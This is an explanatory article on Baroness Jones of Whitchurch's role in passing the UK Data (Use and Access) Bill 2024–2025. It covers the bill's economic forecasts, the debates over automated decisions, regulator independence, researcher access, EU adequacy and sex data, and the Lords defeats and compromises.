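# Baroness Jones of Whitchurch and the passage of the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill, 2024–2025

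## What was the bill, and what did the minister say it was for?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a United Kingdom law on how businesses and public bodies share, check and protect data. It covers the records that firms keep on their customers, digital proof of identity, a national map of buried pipes and cables, NHS computer systems and the general rules on personal data. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a government minister, introduced it as a bill in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of Parliament, in October 2024. She also spoke for the government when the bill came back from the elected House of Commons, and it became law in June 2025.

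### The minister

Maggie Jones has sat in the Lords as a Labour peer since 2006. After Labour won the July 2024 election, she became a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the most junior rank of minister, in both the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Department for Business and Trade. She held both posts throughout the bill's passage, until Baroness Lloyd of Effra succeeded her in the September 2025 reshuffle. Ministers of her rank present positions that the government has already agreed, so most of what she told the Lords was government policy, and departmental economists produced the forecasts she quoted.

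The previous Conservative government had tried twice to pass a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the predecessor bill), first in 2022 and then in a revised version from 2023. The second version reached the Lords, where Jones spoke on it for Labour from the opposition front bench. It fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 election, but much of its text returned in the new bill. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), a transcript taken from the official record, Jones tells peers that she is "back on this old ground again, although with slightly different functions".

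### How a bill that starts in the Lords becomes law

First reading is a formality. At second reading, peers debate the bill's general purpose. In committee, they go through it clause by clause. This bill went to a Grand Committee, which meets outside the main chamber and debates amendments without voting on them. Peers vote on amendments at report stage, when they can change the bill against the government's wishes. After third reading, the bill goes through similar stages in the Commons.

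If the Commons changes the text, the two Houses send it back and forth until they agree, which is known as ping-pong. If each House insists twice on its own position on the same text (double insistence), the whole bill can fall. The Commons can legally override the Lords on most bills, but not on one that began in the Lords. DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* gives the first and last dates below.

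| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Introduction in the Lords |
| 19 November 2024 | Lords second reading |
| 3–18 December 2024 | Grand Committee |
| 21 and 28 January 2025 | Lords report stage |
| 5 February 2025 | Lords third reading |
| 12 February 2025 | Commons second reading |
| 7 May 2025 | Commons report stage and third reading |
| 12 May–11 June 2025 | Ping-pong |
| 19 June 2025 | Royal Assent: the bill becomes an Act |

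### Smart data and digital verification

At second reading, Jones took about eleven minutes to go through the bill's eight parts in order. She said it had three aims: to grow the economy, to support modern digital government and to improve people's lives. She based the economic case on the first three parts.

Part 1 lets ministers set up smart data schemes, in which a business must pass a customer's data to an authorised third party when the customer asks. The third party might use the data to find a cheaper tariff. People already have a right under data protection law to move their data between firms, but a firm may take 30 days and need only do it once. Under a smart data scheme, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Powers for Smart Data* (2024), the firm must hand the data over immediately, through a secure software link and in a common format. It must also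 keep the link open where the service needs it and the customer consents, and supply facts about its own products, such as prices.

Open banking, which does this for payment accounts, is the only live example. Jones said that more than 11 million people were using it by September 2024. Part 1 does not create any new schemes by itself. Ministers must first make regulations for each sector, so the business department did not estimate the overall monetary value of the powers. Later government research, *Potential economic impact of future Smart Data use cases* (2026), valued five possible uses at £26.3 billion between 2028 and 2043, but the forecasts Jones quoted do not include that sum.

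Part 2 covers digital verification services, which let people prove a fact about themselves, such as their age or their right to work, without paper documents. The government publishes rules called the trust framework, and an independent, accredited auditor certifies that a company's service meets them. The company then applies to join a public register, and officials check it for problems such as national security risks in its ownership. Once registered, the company can show a trust mark, and public bodies may send it information about a user who has asked for its service.

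Joining the register is voluntary for companies, and Jones told peers that people who preferred paper documents could keep using them. Lord Vaux, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), feared that employers and estate agents would in practice insist on digital verification. By July 2026 the register held 46 providers and 64 services, according to the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *Digital Verification Services 2026 Annual Report* (2026), but the power to share public records was still not in force.

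Jones said she expected these services to add £4.3 billion to the economy over a decade, for example by cutting checks on new workers from days to minutes. DSIT, in *Powers for digital identity and attributes initiatives* (2024), reached that figure by subtracting £1.5 billion of costs from £5.7 billion of benefits. Its estimates ranged from £1.3 billion to £6.2 billion. The benefits are based on a 2020 study by the consultancy Deloitte, which covered four uses. DSIT assumed that all of the roughly 288 million checks a year in those areas would become digital, with this happening by the seventh year in its central case. About nine-tenths of those checks are for travel and ticketing. DSIT left out what businesses would spend on adapting their own systems.

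The £4.3 billion is best read as the value of a market that works completely. A month before Jones used the word "expected", the UK government's *A way to prove who you are* (2024) said only that a "fully functioning" market "could" create gains of that size, so her wording was stronger than the evidence behind it.

### The underground asset register

Part 3 puts the National Underground Asset Register, a digital map of buried pipes and cables, on a legal footing. The Geospatial Commission estimated in *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) that diggers accidentally hit a pipe or cable 60,000 times a year, at a total cost of £2.4 billion. More than 700 organisations own these assets, and each answers requests for its records separately. The UK government found that workers wait more than six days on average for the information. The bill requires owners to upload their records to one secure map.

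Jones's figure of more than £400 million a year was a cautious rounding of the Commission's estimate, which was £483 million a year once the register is fully operational. The benefits would come from fewer accidents, less office work and quicker work on site. The Commission put the net benefit over ten years at £4.6 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £9.9 billion. The range is wide mainly because it is uncertain how many strikes happen, how many the register would prevent, and how quickly owners and diggers would start using it.

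This forecast is better grounded than the one for digital verification, since an early version of the register was already running in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. But the figure overstates the bill's effect, because the Commission compared the full register with having no register at all, and so credited the legislation with the value of the whole project, including the early version. The gains also depend on further regulations, which officials were still designing in January 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Towards a comprehensive National Underground Asset Register, integrated into the existing ecosystem*, 2026).

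### The rest of the bill

Part 4 allows digital registers of births and deaths in place of paper ones. Part 5 amends the UK GDPR, the general law on personal data that Britain kept from the European Union after Brexit. Jones said she and the government had revisited this part most thoroughly. Her main example was solely automated decisions, which are made about a person with no meaningful human involvement. She argued that the existing rules were so unclear that organisations either avoided making such decisions or added a token human to get round the rules. The bill would permit these decisions more widely and set out the safeguards: a right to be told, to make representations and to have a human step in.

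Part 6 replaces the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, with a board-led Information Commission. Jones described it as modernised, with stronger powers, "and still independent".

Part 7 requires suppliers of NHS and social care software to meet common information standards, which Jones said would save 140,000 hours of NHS staff time a year. It also lets ministers require online platforms to give independent researchers data for studying online safety. When a child dies, a coroner can have the communications regulator, Ofcom, order platforms to preserve data that may be relevant to the death. Jones thanked Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, and the Conservative Lord Bethell for campaigning on the research and coroner measures, which Labour had supported in opposition. Part 7 also makes a technical change to the licensing of smart meter communications. Part 8 contains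 the standard final provisions.

### The £10 billion

Jones's headline claim was that the bill would generate £10 billion over ten years. The figure comes from the government's impact assessment, DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024), which gives an estimate of £9,998 million and a range of £3.2 billion to £18.9 billion. The estimate is a net present value, which is ten years of benefits minus costs, with later years counted for less (here by 3.5% a year). It is not a forecast of GDP, since some of the benefits, such as time saved or better health, may never appear in national income.

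| Group of measures | Net present value over ten years (£ million) |
|---|---|
| Underground asset register | 4,607 |
| Digital verification | 4,253 |
| Data protection and privacy | 616 |
| Home Office measures | 398 |
| Health and care information standards | 138 |
| Reform of the regulator | −14 |
| **Total** | **9,998** |

So the three figures in her speech overlap. The register and digital verification make up almost nine-tenths of the £10 billion. The data protection changes, which peers had fought over hardest in the predecessor bill, account for about 6%, and smart data contributes nothing. Lord Vaux mistook the £10 billion for a claim about smart data that day and called it "a little optimistic". The mistake was easy to make because the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill factsheet* (2024) put the figure directly above a passage on smart data and the asset register.

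The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, rated the assessment "fit for purpose" in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024). That rating covers only the direct effect on business, a saving of £208.5 million a year, and the analysis of small firms. The committee graded the wider cost-benefit work "satisfactory" and asked for more on its assumptions, its risks and the robustness of some estimates.

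The total excludes one large risk, the loss of the EU's ruling that British data protections are adequate. That ruling lets personal data flow freely from the EU to Britain, and it was due to expire in June 2025. DSIT estimated that losing it would cost businesses £190 million to £460 million at once, and £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. It left these costs out because it could not say how likely the loss was or when it might happen. After the bill passed, DSIT's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024), an updated assessment that still carries an October 2024 date, raised the central figure to £10.6 billion and widened the range to between £3.2 billion and £20.1 billion.

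### What had changed since the predecessor bill

Jones told peers that the government had removed measures "watering down the accountability framework", along with others that put protections at risk. This framework requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, for instance by keeping records. She also called the framework "restored", which in practice meant leaving existing duties in place, because the predecessor bill never became law. The Regulatory Policy Committee's list of dropped measures also includes changes to people's right to request their own data and to the rules on high-risk processing. With these measures dropped, the direct savings to business from data protection reform came out much lower than before.

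Peers noticed other plans missing from the bill. Lord Knight, a former Labour minister, was glad to see the end of a plan for the benefits department to look into bank accounts, though Lord Vaux warned that it would return in a separate bill. Lord Stevenson, also Labour, welcomed the removal of a proposal to loosen the rules on direct marketing during elections. The bill also left out the plan to abolish the commissioner who oversees biometrics and surveillance cameras.

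### How peers received it

Nearly everyone in the part of the debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces thought the bill was better than the last one. Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, promised "a largely supportive Opposition", unsurprisingly, since much of the bill had come from his own party. He wanted lighter duties for small firms that hold low-risk data, and he asked how the government would stop terrorists from gaining access to a single map of the country's infrastructure. Jones replied that the previous bill's term "high-risk processing activities" was so vague that it could have added to small firms' burdens. She also said that every use of the map would leave an audit trail and that the security agencies had helped to design its controls.

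Lord Thomas, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, thought the bill too long and complicated for small businesses to follow without lawyers. Since Brexit, references in the UK GDPR to people's rights have pointed to the Human Rights Act, which mostly binds public bodies. Lord Thomas also asked what protected people whose data a private company held, and whether the EU would be satisfied.

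Baroness Kidron, who chairs the children's online rights group 5Rights Foundation, made the sharpest speech. She welcomed the measures on researchers and coroners but told Jones that "a better Bill is not a good Bill". Her main complaint was that a data bill written during an AI boom did so little about AI. She said it had nothing on developers who copy creative work to train their systems, and no new offence covering AI models built to produce child sexual abuse images. She also argued that its definition of scientific research was so broad that a company building a chatbot for an airline might claim the privacy exemptions meant for scientists. Stevenson agreed that the bill left a gap on AI, and he wanted a stronger data regulator to help fill it.

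Jones's opening speech had mentioned AI, but mainly as a reason to clarify the rules on automated decisions. In her reply she pointed to a separate promise of legislation for companies developing the most powerful AI systems, and gave no date. Stevenson interrupted to ask whether people whose work developers had taken would simply have to go to court. She answered that details would follow "in due course". He pressed her again, and Kidron said peers were confused about the plan. Jones said two ministerial colleagues were working on a proposal, and offered to write to the peers.

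## How did she answer peers' objections in committee?

The Grand Committee went through the bill between 3 and 18 December 2024. It could not vote, so peers used amendments mainly to make ministers explain the text, then withdrew them. Jones answered most of the debates, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered a few, including one on moving data protection cases from courts to tribunals.

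### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the UK GDPR gave people a right not to be subject to decisions made by a computer alone that had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An organisation could make such a decision only if it needed to for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

Clause 80 of the bill replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation can now make fully automated decisions about people on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for handling personal data, as long as it provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

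In the main debate on the clause, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Grand Committee debates in the Lords on 16th Dec 2024* (2024), Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said the change "will not wash" and listed nine civil society groups that opposed it. After the committee had finished, he argued more precisely in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that the old law required companies to show why automation was permissible, whereas the new one leaves individuals to enforce their rights.

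Jones replied that the reforms would remove barriers to responsible automation and spell out "stringent safeguards". That answers the complaint that the old rule was unclear, but it doesn't address the fact that the person affected would now have to act. She also told peers that the clause was meant to ensure meaningful human involvement, so that machines would not decide people's futures. This was misleading, because the clause lets machines make significant decisions alone in more cases, and a human gets involved only afterwards, if the person affected asks.

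### A job applicant turned down by software

Lord Lucas, a Conservative, wanted automated systems to explain their decisions to the people affected. He said his daughter's friends were receiving hundreds of unexplained rejections from employers. He accepted that a busy firm could not write to every applicant, but thought software easily could. He had studied Clause 80 but could not find the safeguards Jones described, so he asked her to explain what the law would require for a job application. She agreed to write to him.

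If a program scores and rejects a job application and nobody at the firm looks at it, the safeguards apply, because losing the chance of a job is a significant effect. The firm must tell the applicant about the decision, let her make representations (for instance, that the program misread her qualifications), let her contest the result, and have a person step in if she asks. Jones added that the UK GDPR already makes organisations disclose that they use automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

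The applicant cannot demand an interview or insist that the human reviewer reach a different answer. It is also unclear how much she can learn about her own case. A general account of the program's logic might list experience and test scores as factors without identifying which of them led to her rejection. Lord Holmes, another Conservative, had tabled an amendment to fill this gap by entitling anyone subject to an automated decision to "a personalised explanation of that decision" (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). He asked Jones whether the notification she had described was the same thing. She said she understood that it would be, because each person would get their own notice rather than having to look at a website.

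The notice would be addressed to the individual but would not necessarily give reasons specific to that person. Lucas and Holmes were asking for those reasons, and Jones's reply in the debate did not show where the bill guaranteed them.

Lord Knight, a Labour peer, wanted employers to assess how such systems would affect work before using them. Jones answered that employment law suited the problem better than data protection law, and that ministers would return to it in the Employment Rights Bill. Clement-Jones and Holmes raised it there. In Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill*, Jones agrees that employers should use AI responsibly and points to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a government policy paper from January 2025.

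### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Applicants get these safeguards only if the decision was solely automated, meaning that it had no "meaningful human involvement". An employer therefore has a reason to have a recruiter click "approve" at the end of the process.

Peers tried two ways of closing this gap. Clement-Jones and Knight proposed an amendment requiring the human involved to have the competence, training and authority to change the decision, and to understand the data. Jones had tabled the same amendment to the predecessor bill when she was in opposition. Baroness Kidron and Lord Thomas supported extending the safeguards to decisions that were "predominantly" automated. Viscount Colville, a crossbencher, described a Dutch case in which Uber had dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. The court found the staff's part in the decisions little more than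 symbolic, and Uber had not shown what those staff knew or were qualified to do.

Jones said the bill already excluded token human involvement, and quoted ICO guidance that the involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". She rejected the "predominantly" test because a predominantly automated decision would by definition include meaningful human involvement. Her argument holds if everyone agrees what "meaningful" means. Viscount Camrose, the Conservative spokesman, liked the clear line she drew between automated and other decisions, but said it depended on having suitably qualified people.

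Jones's account of who would decide whether a person's involvement in a decision was meaningful changed as peers questioned her. She first said the bill already covered this. She then told Clement-Jones that the guidance he wanted on the term was unnecessary, because ministers could use regulations to describe what did or did not count. When he challenged that, she said the Secretary of State "does not define" it, and that organisations should judge case by case with help from the ICO. Clement-Jones read back the clause, which lets ministers settle by regulation whether a person's involvement counts as meaningful. Knight asked how a firm could judge this in advance without being punished later for getting it wrong. Jones said the ICO would update its guidance, and offered another letter.

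Leaving the phrase open has some merit, because a fixed list of qualifications would suit neither a mortgage lender nor a hospital well and would soon be out of date. But Jones relied on guidance and ministerial powers to do more than they can. ICO guidance explains how the regulator interprets the law, but a court can interpret it differently. Regulations would be binding, but ministers don't have to make any, and Colville feared that they might use the power to approve a nominal human check. Jones pointed out that ministers must first consult the regulator and get the approval of both Houses.

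The Act kept the open-ended test of "meaningful human involvement" and ministers' powers to define it by regulation. It also requires organisations to consider how far a decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated assessment of someone's characteristics. That helps a little where a recruiter just clicks "approve" on an automated recommendation, but the Act still sets no standard for the recruiter's competence.

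Colville also asked about the government's own algorithms, which departments were supposed to disclose in published records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. He said they had published eight records, while the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had found at least 74 areas where public bodies used automated decisions. In opposition, Jones had wanted to write the standard into law. She now said government policy already made it mandatory, because teams had to commit to publishing a record before they received funding. She added that more records would appear soon. The funding rule gives departments an incentive to publish, but a government can drop a policy without asking Parliament.

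### The regulator's duties and independence

The bill gave the new Information Commission the principal objective of securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in its use. The regulator also had to consider secondary matters, including innovation, competition, crime prevention and national security.

Clement-Jones wanted to remove these lesser duties. He thought they treated data protection as an obstacle to growth and would make a lenient regulator more lenient. He said that in 2021–22 the ICO received more than 40,000 complaints, and under the UK GDPR issued four fines totalling £633,000 and no enforcement notices. It relied instead on reprimands, which carry no penalty. The Home Office received three in 2022 and another in 2024.

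Jones replied that the other duties "sit below" the principal objective "and do not compete with it". Clement-Jones found this helpful, and it is a fair reading of the text, which the Act kept. But the ranking still leaves room for leniency towards business. In the same answer, Jones said the principal objective itself involved balancing the interests of the people whose data it is against those of the organisations using it and the wider public. A commissioner could therefore favour business when deciding what level of protection was "appropriate", without relying on the innovation duty.

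She was less convincing on reprimands. Clement-Jones had proposed limiting how many the ICO could give one organisation before taking stronger action. Jones said the ICO did not commonly give several to the same organisation and needed discretion when it did. She didn't address the Home Office example.

Peers also worried about the commission's independence. Ministers would appoint its non-executive members, and it would have to consult the Secretary of State on its codes of practice. Clement-Jones wanted Parliament to take over the government's role in appointments. Jones said the arrangements followed normal corporate governance, and that ministers would have to consult the commission's chair before appointing anyone. This is a modest protection, because the chair would have no veto.

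A stronger point in her favour was that the government had dropped the predecessor bill's plan for ministers to issue a statement of priorities to the regulator. Lucas wanted the plan restored, but Jones refused. At second reading she had also quoted the commissioner's view that the reforms would maintain the ICO's independence. Clement-Jones thought little of that endorsement, noting that the commissioner had welcomed both bills even though the second left out measures the ICO had supported in the first.

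### Researcher access

On 18 December the committee reached Clause 123, on researchers' access to platforms' data. Peers in all parties liked the idea but wanted to change the wording, and Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Lord Bethell and Baroness Kidron during the 2024 Parliament* (2024) shows why. Under the clause, the Secretary of State "may" make regulations. Kidron wanted "must", with a 12-month deadline. She had counted 119 uses of "must" in the bill and 262 of "may", and said she had learned the hard way that ministers' warm words were a poor substitute for clear law.

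Bethell said researchers' access to platform data was getting worse. Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its platforms, and X had restricted the API researchers used to collect posts. He wanted Ofcom to be able to use its full powers under the Online Safety Act to enforce the new scheme. He also wanted to stop platforms using their terms of service to block research, and to let researchers based abroad take part if they were studying harm to British users.

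According to Parallel Parliament, Jones replied that ministers could already do most of what peers wanted under the clause as drafted. They could use the Online Safety Act's enforcement powers, set the test for who counted as a researcher, and admit researchers from overseas. She was sympathetic about terms of service and said the government was considering the problem. She also said her department would consult as soon as possible after Ofcom had published a report on researchers' access.

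She had a reasonable case for waiting, because the scheme would have to settle who could see sensitive data and how to protect it, and Camrose had raised concerns about this. But a duty to act within 12 months would still have left time to read Ofcom's report. Her assurances showed that the power was wide enough, which nobody had much doubted, but did not commit anyone to using it. Kidron told her, "I do not think I heard an answer to the may/must issue."

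Kidron also asked whether a company could keep safety data from researchers by copying a lawyer into every email and then claiming legal privilege. Jones promised to reply in writing.

The Act kept the word "may", so ministers are allowed but not required to make regulations. Kidron's version would have required them by 19 June 2026, but the Act set no date. No platform has to hand over data under the new power until ministers make regulations. Ofcom published its report in July 2025, three weeks after Royal Assent, with options ranging from clarifying the existing rules to setting up an independent body to manage access.

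### EU adequacy

The EU was due to review its adequacy ruling, which allowed data to flow to Britain, in 2025. Clement-Jones wanted the government to publish an assessment of the bill's effect on the ruling before that review. Thomas, the former senior judge, compared this to a health check: "Normally one has the full-scale medical first."

Jones said that renewal of the EU's data adequacy decisions was a priority and that the government had designed the bill with this in mind. Ministers had changed proposals that worried the EU. She argued that the EU should now carry out its review without British interference. This was a sensible negotiating position, because a published list of weak points could have helped critics in Brussels, but it also meant that Parliament had to trust the government's confidence in its legal position.

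Thomas also returned to his question about data held by private companies. EU law gives people a fundamental right to data protection that they can use against companies. The government had written in its memorandum on the bill that in Britain processing by a private body "will not usually engage convention rights", the rights that the Human Rights Act protects. Jones accepted that people generally could not sue a company for breaching those rights, but said they could sue it for breaching data protection law, which courts must interpret in line with convention rights. Thomas still thought it odd to protect a fundamental right indirectly.

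The police clauses raised the same issue. The bill ended the rule that officers must record why they looked at someone's data, though systems would still log the time and, where possible, the person. Clement-Jones said this broke with EU law and removed a deterrent, citing the Metropolitan Police's investigation of more than 100 staff over access to information about Sarah Everard, whom a serving officer had murdered. Jones answered that an officer who was snooping was unlikely to record the real reason. She said ending the rule would save 1.5 million police hours a year, worth about £42.8 million. Clement-Jones's best response was that having to type a reason makes people think first. He also warned that Britain would "almost certainly" lose its separate EU permission for police data because of the bill's national security exemptions.

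The European Commission extended both of its data adequacy decisions for the UK by six months so that it could assess the final Act, and in December 2025 it renewed them until December 2031. Jones was right about the outcome, and her critics were too pessimistic.

### The promised AI bill

Several peers wanted to use the data bill to regulate AI more generally. Camrose proposed adding five principles from the last government's AI white paper, including safety, fairness and a means of redress. Jones said that data protection law already covered these principles for automated decisions. She agreed that it could not deal with every risk from AI, and pointed to separate legislation for the rest.

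Baroness Jones promised separate legislation on AI but did not say what form it would take. On 10 December she said that "we will bring forward a separate piece of legislation on AI". When Clement-Jones asked whether she meant a bill, a draft bill or a consultation, she referred the committee to the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session. In that speech, the government had promised to work towards rules for the most powerful AI models. HSF Kramer's *DUA (Lipa) Second Reading The AI void*, a law firm's note on the earlier debate, pointed out that the speech did not include the expected AI bill. Holmes asked again six days later, and Baroness Jones said she could add nothing.

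Camrose expected that the AI bill, even if it arrived, would cover only the largest developers and miss "smaller AI fish". Kidron feared that it would also ignore how AI affects children day to day. Neither could check these fears against a text, because the government had still not introduced an AI bill when the data bill became law in June 2025. By then ministers had put it off until at least the next session. Peers who had dropped amendments to wait for it got nothing in return during the data bill's passage.

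### How she argued

Jones most often answered that existing law already covered the problem. When Clement-Jones wanted a new offence of digital identity theft, she cited the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and the Data Protection Act. This answer works well when existing law offers the same remedy, but less well when the amendment asks for something more, such as reasons specific to the person affected by an automated decision.

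She also relied heavily on the views of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted to spare companies from having to notify everyone whose details they took from the open electoral register, a list that firms can buy for marketing. Jones had co-signed the same proposals when Labour was in opposition, but in committee she responded by explaining the ICO's view. When Harding asked for the government's view instead, Jones said that ministers were listening carefully to the commissioner.

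She also responded to objections by offering letters and meetings. "I will write, we will meet", she told peers on 10 December, adding that they could take it for granted. Clement-Jones began asking for "a must-write letter" and later for a "will write letter on stilts". The offers had some value in a committee that could not vote, because they gave peers time to negotiate before report stage. They also moved some of the hardest questions out of the debate.

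Sometimes she answered frankly. When asked to extend Tell Us Once, which lets bereaved people report a death to several public bodies at once, she said it ran on "ancient technology" and that she had learned this only on taking over the brief. She was less tactful when Camrose wanted ministers to lay the rules for digital verification services before Parliament, doubting that Parliament "would make a great deal of sense" of such a technical document. Clement-Jones took this as "Hands off, Parliament".

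The most awkward objections drew on positions she had taken in opposition. Holmes joked that Christmas was bringing her the "Ghost of Amendments Past". On 16 December Clement-Jones read out part of a speech she had made that April, from the opposition front bench, about data communities. These are groups of people who pool their data rights and let someone they trust exercise them together, for example to bargain with a platform. She had called this "an area in which the ICO could take a lead", and had proposed a deadline for the regulator to do the work. Clement-Jones said he hoped she would take it forward herself now that she was in government.

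She said the government still thought the idea worth exploring and was talking to businesses about it. She added that the UK GDPR did not stop people from authorising others to exercise certain rights for them. She offered Kidron a meeting but no longer proposed a deadline.

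## Where was the government defeated or persuaded on matters other than copyright?

Jones was away when peers first voted on the bill. Lord Vallance led for the government on both days of report stage, 21 and 28 January 2025, and again at third reading on 5 February. By then Jones was back but still recovering, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament. Lord Ponsonby, a justice minister, spoke for the government on sexually explicit deepfakes. So Vallance and Ponsonby announced the concessions made in those weeks, including some on questions that Jones had answered in committee.

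Labour had no majority in the Lords, and the government usually lost when the Conservatives voted against it in large numbers. On 21 January, Conservatives cast 170 of the 186 votes for an amendment on the underground asset register, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). They also backed Viscount Camrose's attempt to write AI principles into the rules on automated decisions, but it failed by 79 votes to 112 after the dinner break, when far fewer peers were voting. The Commons, where Labour had a large majority, could then reverse any amendment the Lords had won.

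### What counts as scientific research

Data protection law gives scientific researchers some latitude, for example to reuse data collected for another purpose. Clause 67 of the bill defined scientific research as any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. Viscount Colville feared that AI companies would describe their product development as research and reuse people's data without consent. He withdrew an amendment on this in committee, then proposed at report stage that the research must also be "conducted in the public interest".

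Lord Markham, a former Conservative health minister, thought this would still allow commercial research that benefited the public. Vallance replied that the clause added a test of reasonableness, and so was "narrowing not broadening the current position". Peers backed Colville by 258 votes to 138, but the Commons later removed his wording.

When the bill returned on 12 May, Jones formally moved that the Lords accept the removal, but Vallance argued for it. Colville offered a different wording, from the Frascati Manual, an international guide to measuring research. His wording defined scientific research as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and required researchers to follow appropriate ethical, legal and professional standards.

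Colville wanted to require companies to consider the definition before they reused anyone's data. His best argument was that a person who objected would otherwise have to complain to the ICO, which was dealing with only 12% of data protection complaints within 90 days, against a target of 80%. By then, he said in the debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the company would already have trained its model on the data. He added that more than 14 leading law firms had read the government's test as loosening or broadening the definition.

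Two scientists spoke against him. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher who works on medical AI, said his team had needed more than 18 months to get permission to reuse data from patients on a Covid isolation ward. He expected another legal test to add paperwork and drive some researchers to other work. Lord Winston, a Labour peer, said such an amendment would have stopped British research on in vitro fertilisation when the public and Parliament were hostile to it. Lord Clement-Jones could not see how the wording would have had that effect.

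Vallance objected that requiring work to be "creative" might exclude scientists who repeat an experiment to check it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. He also objected that the manual takes "systematic" to mean budgeted, which might exclude early work with no funding. He pointed out that the bill let ministers narrow access to the research provisions if companies misused them.

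Vallance had the better case on the drafting. He was also right that Clause 67 did not let companies reuse data without restriction, since they would still need a lawful basis and would have to treat people fairly. But that lawful basis need not be consent. Colville worried that the definition covered AI product development, and if the old definition already did, it does not help that the new one is no wider. Baroness Kidron said she had asked several times in committee whether research into persuasive design, meaning ways to keep children using a product, would count as science, and had never had an answer.

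The Lords adopted Colville's second wording, but the Commons rejected it by 304 votes to 68 on 14 May, according to Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025). The Act keeps the government's definition.

### Digital verification and records of sex

Clement-Jones returned at report stage to the trust framework for digital verification services, with an amendment requiring ministers to lay it before Parliament, as two Lords committees had recommended. Vallance repeated Jones's December argument that the framework was a technical document. Camrose called the amendment sensible, but only two Conservatives voted for it and it lost by 87 votes to 157. The Act therefore does not require ministers to lay the framework before Parliament.

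Lord Lucas won two votes on the accuracy of public records. According to Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025), peers voted 205 to 159 for his amendment requiring the Secretary of State to assess whether 15 public authorities, including the driving licence agency and the tax office, could reliably establish the facts they recorded about people. A linked change required any information they shared with verification services to be accurate and clearly defined. A week later, peers voted 120 to 105 for his "data dictionary", which would make public bodies define personal attributes in the same way.

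The amendments were worded generally, but most of the argument was about how sex is recorded. People can change the sex shown on a passport or driving licence without obtaining a gender recognition certificate. Lucas's supporters feared that a digital service would present that entry as proof of biological sex.

At second reading Jones said that people could prove their sex or gender digitally just as they could already prove their sex with a passport. In *The government's Data Bill*, the campaign group Sex Matters called her reply to the amendments in committee "disappointing". In January Vallance told peers that officials were already working on common standards for such data, and that the bill did not change how departments recorded it.

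The Commons removed all three changes. In April 2025, before the bill came back to the Lords, the Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. On 12 May Vallance said that nobody could use passport data to check biological sex, because passports do not record it. That contradicted the example Jones had given in November. Lord Arbuthnot, who had pressed the point for months, thanked Vallance for making it clear.

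Camrose now revived two of Lucas's changes in a narrower form, covering only sex and defining it as biological. He won both votes, 200 to 183 and 164 to 152. The Liberal Democrats abstained because the equality regulator was still writing guidance on the judgment. Viscount Hailsham, a Conservative, also declined to support Camrose. He described a friend who had changed gender and feared that a passport marked "male" would cause her trouble at borders.

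Vallance argued that verification services would only let people do digitally what they already did on paper, mostly to prove things such as their age or right to work. He also argued that pushing public bodies to record biological sex where they didn't need it could breach people's right to privacy. He relied on the existing legal duty to keep data accurate, but this did not reassure Baroness Ludford, a Liberal Democrat. She said public records of sex had become muddled even though that duty had been in force for a decade.

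Vallance's one new promise was that ministers would consider when biological sex was relevant, and take this into account in the code of practice, before letting public bodies share records with verification services. The sharing power was still not in force in July 2026, so the promise had not yet had any practical effect.

The Commons insisted on removing both provisions, by 371 votes to 98 and 366 to 98. When the bill returned to the Lords on 19 May, nobody forced another vote on them. Baroness Fox, a non-affiliated peer, acknowledged in Parallel Parliament that the government had made clarifications "and potentially concessions", but thought the problem was unresolved. The Act contains none of the Lords' wording on sex data.

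### Security of the underground map

The dispute over the asset register ended in a compromise. At report stage, Camrose proposed requiring ministers to give cybersecurity guidance before anyone received information from the register, and won the vote by 186 to 162.

The Commons removed his wording, but on 12 May the government proposed a replacement drafted with help from the security services. It applied to security in general, so the guidance could cover staff vetting as well as computer security. It also extended to Northern Ireland and was addressed to the people using the register. Vallance said this would avoid publishing details of the register's own defences.

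Jones moved the replacement and Vallance explained it. Camrose thanked her for tabling it and for her "constructive engagement throughout the progress of the Bill". Camrose had pressed for a duty on ministers and got a broader one, which is now in the Act. Among the government's Lords defeats on matters other than copyright, this was the one that ministers most clearly turned into something both sides wanted.

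### Sexually explicit deepfakes

Baroness Owen, a Conservative, wanted to make it a crime to create a sexually explicit fake image of an adult without consent. She had brought her own bill on the subject, and she tabled amendments to the data bill in committee. On 18 December Jones told her that the government would keep its manifesto promise to ban such images "in this Session" of Parliament, but did not offer to do it in this bill. Owen also wanted to cover fake intimate audio, which Jones said would be a new area of law that the government was keeping under review.

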